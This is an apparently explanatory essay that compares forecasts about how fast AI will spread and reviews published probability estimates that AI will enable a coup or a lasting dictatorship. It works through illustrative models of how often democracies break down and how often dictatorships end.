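MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for a break on a comparison of growth rates. They estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. AI adds little to research at present, but they argue that once its contribution rivals that of human researchers, total research effort will start to grow at closer to AI's rate. They expect mathematics and computer science to advance fastest, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to lag behind.

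Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed most of life over decades. They distinguish between improving AI models, building useful products, and the slower process by which people and organisations adopt those products and reorganise around them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest in high-stakes work, where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators are watching.

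Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people are powerful mainly because of their tools and institutions, and will be able to use AI as another tool. They therefore expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work supervising AI. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers would itself concentrate power. On their view, most historical rates should carry over for some time, because their causes will change slowly.

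MacAskill and Moorhouse base their estimate of AI's growth on how fast developers have been improving it. The computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to roughly a third each year.

Those trends don't measure how much faster research goes when AI does some of it, and the argument depends on that speedup. A company could hand much of its research to AI and still gain little speed if its staff spent the time they saved checking the results.

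Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity shows how slowly a technology can spread. Electric motors supplied roughly 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half in 1920.

If firms adopt AI at a similar pace, that would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. It would also fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's, because AI could automate research inside a few companies before most others had reorganised around it. Measuring how much AI speeds up research would test more directly whether a break is coming, especially if independent researchers did the measuring.

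Slow adoption would matter much more for some historical rates than for others. The argument that rulers will stop needing their people depends on AI replacing workers across a whole economy, so if most firms adopt it slowly, that need should continue to support democracy for a while. Much less adoption could change the rate of coups. A ruler who wanted AI to protect him from his own army might need to equip only a presidential guard, and he would not have to show a profit. Armies often buy equipment slowly, but frightened governments can act faster than most firms. In Beraja and colleagues' data, Chinese police bought more facial-recognition AI within three months of a rise in local unrest.

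## What probabilities have been derived, and how do they depend on their assumptions?

Only a few people have published a probability that somebody will use AI to seize a country, or that a dictatorship will take over the world and last. Their figures range from about 0.003 to 10 per cent, largely because they estimate different events.

### A world government that lasts a thousand years

The oldest of these figures comes from Caplan's 2008 chapter, which gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Caplan admitted that this involved guesswork. He also gave figures for several conditions, which 80,000 Hours quotes in full.

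| Condition | Caplan's probability |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not decrease | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 250, partly because of how they are defined. A world government can hardly emerge while the number of independent countries stays the same, so we learn little from the 0.1 per cent about what makes totalitarianism likely. The 25 per cent is more informative. If a world totalitarian government requires the number of countries to fall to one, Caplan's 5 per cent implies about a 20 per cent chance of such a fall, since 20 per cent times 25 per cent is 5 per cent. Counting past cases could not supply either the 20 or the 25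 per cent, because there has never been a world government.

Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan used his estimate to warn that exaggerated fears of other disasters could persuade countries to unite, and that unification could turn out to be the greater threat. He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over this. If his 5 per cent is spread evenly over the thousand years, it comes to about 0.4 per cent in an eighty-year lifetime. That is not negligible, so he may expect most of the risk to come in later centuries.

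An older 80,000 Hours profile put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism "much lower" than 5 per cent because it expected most long-lasting totalitarian regimes to end eventually. Caplan's 5 per cent estimate was for a totalitarian world government that lasts at least a thousand years, so the two estimates could both be right.

### Three guesses multiplied together

Clare's estimate in his 80,000 Hours profile covers roughly the next century. It multiplies three chances, each of which assumes that the previous step has happened:

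1. Future technologies, particularly AI, make it technically possible for a regime to entrench itself: 25 per cent.
2. A leader or group tries to do so: 25 per cent.
3. They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed: 5 per cent.

The product is about 0.3 per cent. 80,000 Hours calls this a rough calculation and says it is quite uncertain about all three inputs.

An earlier version of the profile reached a much lower figure, 0.003 per cent or about 1 in 33,000, by multiplying three estimates. Clare gave a 10 per cent chance that somebody would at some point invent an AI system that gave its controller a decisive edge. He gave a 3 per cent chance that a totalitarian state would invent it first, or that the first state to invent it would become totalitarian. He then gave such a state a 1 per cent chance of entrenching its rule for ever.

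The newer estimate is about a hundred times higher, although no single factor rose by more than about eightfold. The steps in the calculation also changed, and the earlier version had no deadline. The record of past dictatorships did not change enough between the two versions to explain the increase, so the difference comes from Clare's judgement and from how he divided up the problem.

David Althaus, who co-wrote the report on malevolent rulers, criticised the earlier figure. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all of humanity's future, but thought there was perhaps more than a 1 per cent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a substantial part of it and cause enormous suffering.

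Althaus also doubted Clare's claim that other countries would have strong reasons to resist such a regime. He pointed out that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to do now. He roughly estimated that autocracies produce 20 to 25 per cent of the world's output. A naive extrapolation would give them the same share of the future if they never reformed.

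Althaus's wartime example also supports Clare to some extent. The Soviet Union was itself totalitarian and made a pact with Hitler in 1939, but after he invaded in 1941, it did most of the fighting against his army. Extrapolating from today's share of world output also assumes that these regimes will last, which is the point in dispute. His stronger point is that a regime could do enormous harm without ruling the whole world.

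80,000 Hours partly accepts this in its current profile, which says that control of a powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. But the third step of the calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals. If that means foreign rivals, the 0.3 per cent estimate leaves out this route.

History offers the most evidence on the second step, and 25 per cent looks low. The profile describes Chinese emperors who took supposed elixirs of immortality, and the money that Kim Il-Sung and Nazarbayev spent on trying to live longer. With about ninety autocracies in the world, it would be surprising if nobody tried to use a technology that could keep them in power for ever. Raising this step to 90 per cent would raise the total to 1.1 per cent. However, many of the extra attempts would come from weak states with little hope of success, so the third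 figure should then fall.

Clare's estimate multiplies three figures, so small disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement about the result. Halving all three gives 0.04 per cent, while doubling all three gives 2.5 per cent, which is 64 times as much.

The steps also depend on one another. Suppose that, once entrenchment is possible, the technology is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody tries and a 1 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds. If it is strong, the chances are 40 and 9 per cent. The averages are 25 and 5 per cent, the same as Clare's, and multiplying them gives a 1.25 per cent chance of a successful attempt. The correct figure in this example is 1.85 per cent, because people try more often when they are more likely to succeed, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by about a third.

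### A coup in the United States

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next thirty years was "10% or something". His estimate includes coups whose regimes don't last. Considering only existing political trends and ignoring AI, he put the chance of a coup at about 2 per cent.

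When asked about the next five years, he said there was a risk but gave no number. A cleaner transcript of the same interview, in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, shows that his concern about such a short period depends on AI systems taking over AI research, which could produce far more capable systems sooner than most people expect.

The 10 per cent and 2 per cent estimates may not refer to the same event. An AI-enabled coup can't happen without AI, so the 2 per cent presumably covers ordinary coups and takeovers by elected leaders. If the 10 per cent includes these events too, AI adds about eight percentage points to the risk. If it doesn't, the total risk to American democracy is closer to 12 per cent.

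Davidson's starting figure of 2 per cent over thirty years works out at 0.067 per cent a year, almost the same as Treisman's estimate of 0.07 per cent for the United States on V-Dem's measure. Davidson did not say where his figure came from, so the match may be a coincidence, but his figure is within the range of published historical estimates.

His 10 per cent corresponds to 0.35 per cent a year, about five times as much. His reasons for the increase were rapid progress in AI, little interest in regulating AI companies, and a president who was succeeding in extending his own powers. These are good reasons to expect a higher risk, but we can't work out from them whether to multiply it by two, five or twenty.

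### Four estimates of different things

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is broader still. It covers existential catastrophe, which he defines as an event that destroys nearly all of humanity's potential, whether or not anyone survives. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he put the total risk over the next century at roughly one in six, including one in ten from AI. An unrecoverable dystopia is only one part of that total, which also includes threats such as engineered pandemics.

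| Estimate | What has to happen | Deadline | How long it must last | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan | A totalitarian government rules the world | 1,000 years | At least 1,000 years | 5% |
| Clare, current | A leader or group uses technology to entrench its rule | About a century | Indefinitely | 0.3% |
| Davidson | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | No minimum | About 10% |
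| Ord | Any existential catastrophe | A century | Humanity's potential never recovers | About 17% |

The figures in the table are probabilities of different events, so it would make no sense to average them or use one to refute another. A coup in Washington that collapsed after a year would count toward Davidson's figure but nobody else's. If China's rulers used AI to stay in power for a thousand years without expanding, that would not count toward Caplan's figure or Davidson's.

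Clare's figure also looks much lower than Caplan's partly because it covers a tenth of the time. Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5 per cent comes to about 0.5 per cent a century, which is close to Clare's 0.3 per cent. The two estimates still differ in what they count, since Clare's regime has to last longer and Caplan's has to rule the whole world.

A group could also gain extreme power without doing anything that Davidson would call a coup. Rose Hadshar thinks elections could continue but stop mattering once a small elite had powerful enough AI, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of her view in the introduction to an interview. In its profile of extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely" and gives the problem its highest priority, above stable totalitarianism. This ranking is consistent because extreme power concentration can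 happen in more ways than stable totalitarianism and doesn't have to last for ever.

History supports some parts of these estimates much better than others.

| Part of the estimate | What history provides | What remains a judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk to a democracy without AI | Yearly breakdown rates for similar countries | Which countries and which measure to use |
| How much AI changes that risk | Partial precedents, such as foreign troops who protected a ruler | The size and timing of the change |
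| Whether lasting entrenchment becomes possible | No case so far | Nearly everything |
| Whether somebody tries | Many rulers who tried to stay in power for life | Who will have the technology |
| Whether they succeed | Lifetimes of past regimes and the causes of their fall | Whether AI removes those causes |
| Whether one government comes to rule the world | No case so far | Nearly everything |

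According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord warned readers not to treat his figures as precise or completely objective, and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. Estimates of the risk of lasting totalitarianism may not be even that accurate, since Clare's changed by two orders of magnitude between versions.

The three calculations below are illustrations with invented rates. They show which assumptions matter most, and are not forecasts.

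### How much does AI multiply the risk?

Suppose a stable democracy has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking down each year. Over thirty years, its chance of breaking down is:

1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 3 per cent

If AI makes a breakdown ten times as likely, the yearly chance rises to 1 per cent and the chance over thirty years to 26 per cent.

| Effect of AI on the yearly chance | Yearly chance | Chance over 30 years |
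| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 3% |
| Doubles it | 0.2% | 6% |
| Multiplies it by five | 0.5% | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 1% | 26% |

Two people who agree about the history can therefore disagree about whether the danger is small or serious. A tenfold error in the starting rate would matter just as much, and Treisman's estimates for the United States differ by far more than that depending on the measure. But we can check a starting rate against past breakdowns, while checking the multiplier would require cases of democracies with advanced AI, and there are none yet.

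The multiplier could also change over the thirty years. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Davidson says the danger will probably appear and be decided within about four years, perhaps without an election in between. AI would have to make a breakdown five times as likely in each of the thirty years to raise the total risk from his 2 per cent to his 10 per cent. If AI raised the risk for only four years, the yearly chance in those years would have to be about 2.2 per cent, or 32 times the normal rate, to reach the same total.

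Ten quiet years are mildly reassuring if the risk is spread evenly over time. But if it is concentrated in a few years after AI can replace soldiers and officials, we learn almost nothing about it from quiet years before then.

### Can a small doubt decide the long run?

Now suppose a dictatorship has a 3 per cent chance of ending each year, somewhat below the average for past dictatorships. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is:

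0.97^1000 ≈ 0.00000000000006

That is about 6 in 100 trillion. But suppose we are only 99 per cent confident in the 3 per cent figure, and think there is a 1 per cent chance that AI would lower the rate to 0.01 per cent a year. A regime with that lower rate has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The overall chance becomes:

(0.99 × 0.97^1000) + (0.01 × 0.9999^1000) ≈ 0.9 per cent

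Almost all of this comes from the second term. The average yearly rate has fallen only from 3 to 2.97 per cent, but the chance of a thousand-year regime has risen by a factor of about 150 billion.

Estimates like Clare's and Caplan's therefore depend mainly on how much credence we give the very low rate. If we gave it a 0.1 per cent chance of being right, the estimate would be 0.09 per cent, and at 5 per cent it would be 4.5 per cent. More precise figures for the lifetimes of past dictatorships would not help us choose between these credences.

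Watching an actual AI-equipped dictatorship would give us evidence only slowly. If we began with 1 per cent credence in the low rate and the regime survived for fifty years, we should raise our credence to only about 4 per cent. After a century it would be 17 per cent, and after about 150 years the low rate would become more likely than not. We might find out much sooner whether the low rate applies by studying how the regime protects itself, for example if we learned that officials could still change the instructions of its AI systems.

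Caplan's figures depend heavily on a world government being unlike any past regime. By the same arithmetic, a regime with a 25 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years has about a 0.14 per cent chance of ending each year. The average for dictatorships since 1946 is 4.9 per cent, about 35 times as high. Caplan has a reason to expect a large drop, because a world government would have no freer neighbours to undermine it, but whether the drop would be that large is a judgement.

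This kind of reasoning can also exaggerate the risk. We can always imagine another mechanism that would make a regime last, and giving each one a 1 per cent chance would soon produce an alarming total. Even a credence of 1 per cent needs support from an account of how AI would deal with everything that has ended past dictatorships.

### How much time would a country spend in dictatorship?

The first two calculations treat the start and end of a dictatorship separately. To combine them, let a be the yearly chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship, and b the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy. Over a very long period, the country moves in each direction equally often, so the share of time it spends in dictatorship is:

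a / (a + b)

If a is 0.1 per cent, the country spends about 3 per cent of its time in dictatorship when b is 3 per cent, and about 91 per cent when b is 0.01 per cent. Democracy is equally secure in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how hard it is to recover from dictatorship.

Those are long-run averages, which can take many centuries to approach. The next table shows the chance that a country that starts as a democracy will be a dictatorship at various later dates.

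| Time from the start | 3% yearly chance of recovery | 0.01% yearly chance | No recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 100 years | 3.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | 3.2% | 61% | 63% |
| Very long run | 3.2% | 91% | 100% |

The chance of regaining democracy after losing it hardly matters over the next thirty years, the period Davidson considered in his estimate. The main question for that period is how AI changes the chance of losing democracy. The chance of regaining it matters far more over the next thousand years.

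In this model, b is the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy. This is lower than the chance that a particular regime falls, because another dictatorship often takes over. AI could therefore lower b without making any single regime more durable, if it made it easier for a new dictatorship to seize power after the old one fell.

The model also describes one country, not the world. If each of the 179 countries that V-Dem tracks had a 91 per cent chance of being a dictatorship, and their fates were independent, the chance that all were dictatorships at once would be about one in 26 million. Their fates are not independent, because one country might conquer others or sell them the same security systems, and the last democracies might come under great pressure. But surviving democracies could help other countries recover, so b might fall sharply only once few democracies were left.

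### Is permanent dictatorship certain in the end?

The last column of the table suggests a much stronger argument. Permanent dictatorship is eventually certain, however small the yearly chance of losing democracy, if that chance never falls towards zero and recovery is impossible. This seems to show that we should worry about even the tiniest risk, but it depends on both assumptions.

A dictatorship is permanent only if recovery is literally impossible. With even a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of recovery, every dictatorship eventually ends, and the country is free 9 per cent of the time in the long run. But the average dictatorship would still last 10,000 years, so it is little comfort that none is permanent. The ratio between the rates of losing and recovering democracy matters more than whether either is exactly zero. If the chance of losing democracy were also very low, say 0.001 per cent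 a year, the country would spend only 9 per cent of its time in dictatorship, even though each dictatorship would last 10,000 years on average.

Ord, quoted in the older 80,000 Hours profile, thinks that even the worst dystopias must end eventually. He would still count one as an existential catastrophe if, when it ended, humanity was much more likely to die out or collapse than to recover. In his view, a regime that lasted until an outside force destroyed humanity would have done permanent damage without lasting for ever. The formula above leaves out this possibility because it assumes that every dictatorship that permanently ends is replaced by democracy.

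The second assumption makes a permanent dictatorship certain rather than just possible. Suppose recovery is impossible, but the chance of losing democracy starts at 0.1 per cent a year and falls by a twentieth every year as safeguards improve. The chance that the country ever becomes a dictatorship is only about 2 per cent, even over infinite time, because the yearly risks shrink so fast that their sum stays small.

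In the Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson describes a dangerous period that will pass if AI systems throughout the government, army and economy follow the law and maintain a balance of power. He first says this could eliminate the risk of an AI-enabled coup, then corrects himself, because people could still vote to give up democracy. So he doesn't think the chance of losing democracy would fall to zero. But at a constant risk of 0.001 per cent a year, it would take about 69,000 years to reach an even chance of permanent dictatorship.

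If AI can make a dictatorship permanent, it may also be able to make a democracy nearly permanent, and the argument ignores this. Let c be the yearly chance that an ordinary democracy becomes so well protected that it can never fall. Each country then ends up in one permanent state or the other, and the chance that it ends up as a dictatorship is:

a / (a + c)

With a at 0.1 per cent, this probability is 50 per cent if c is also 0.1 per cent, and 9 per cent if c is 1 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent only if c is zero, so anyone who says permanent dictatorship is certain has to explain why AI could protect a dictator's rule for ever but could never do the same for a constitution. One possible reason is that a democracy, as Davidson acknowledges, has to let its citizens change the rules, while a dictator can try to stop anyone from changing his.
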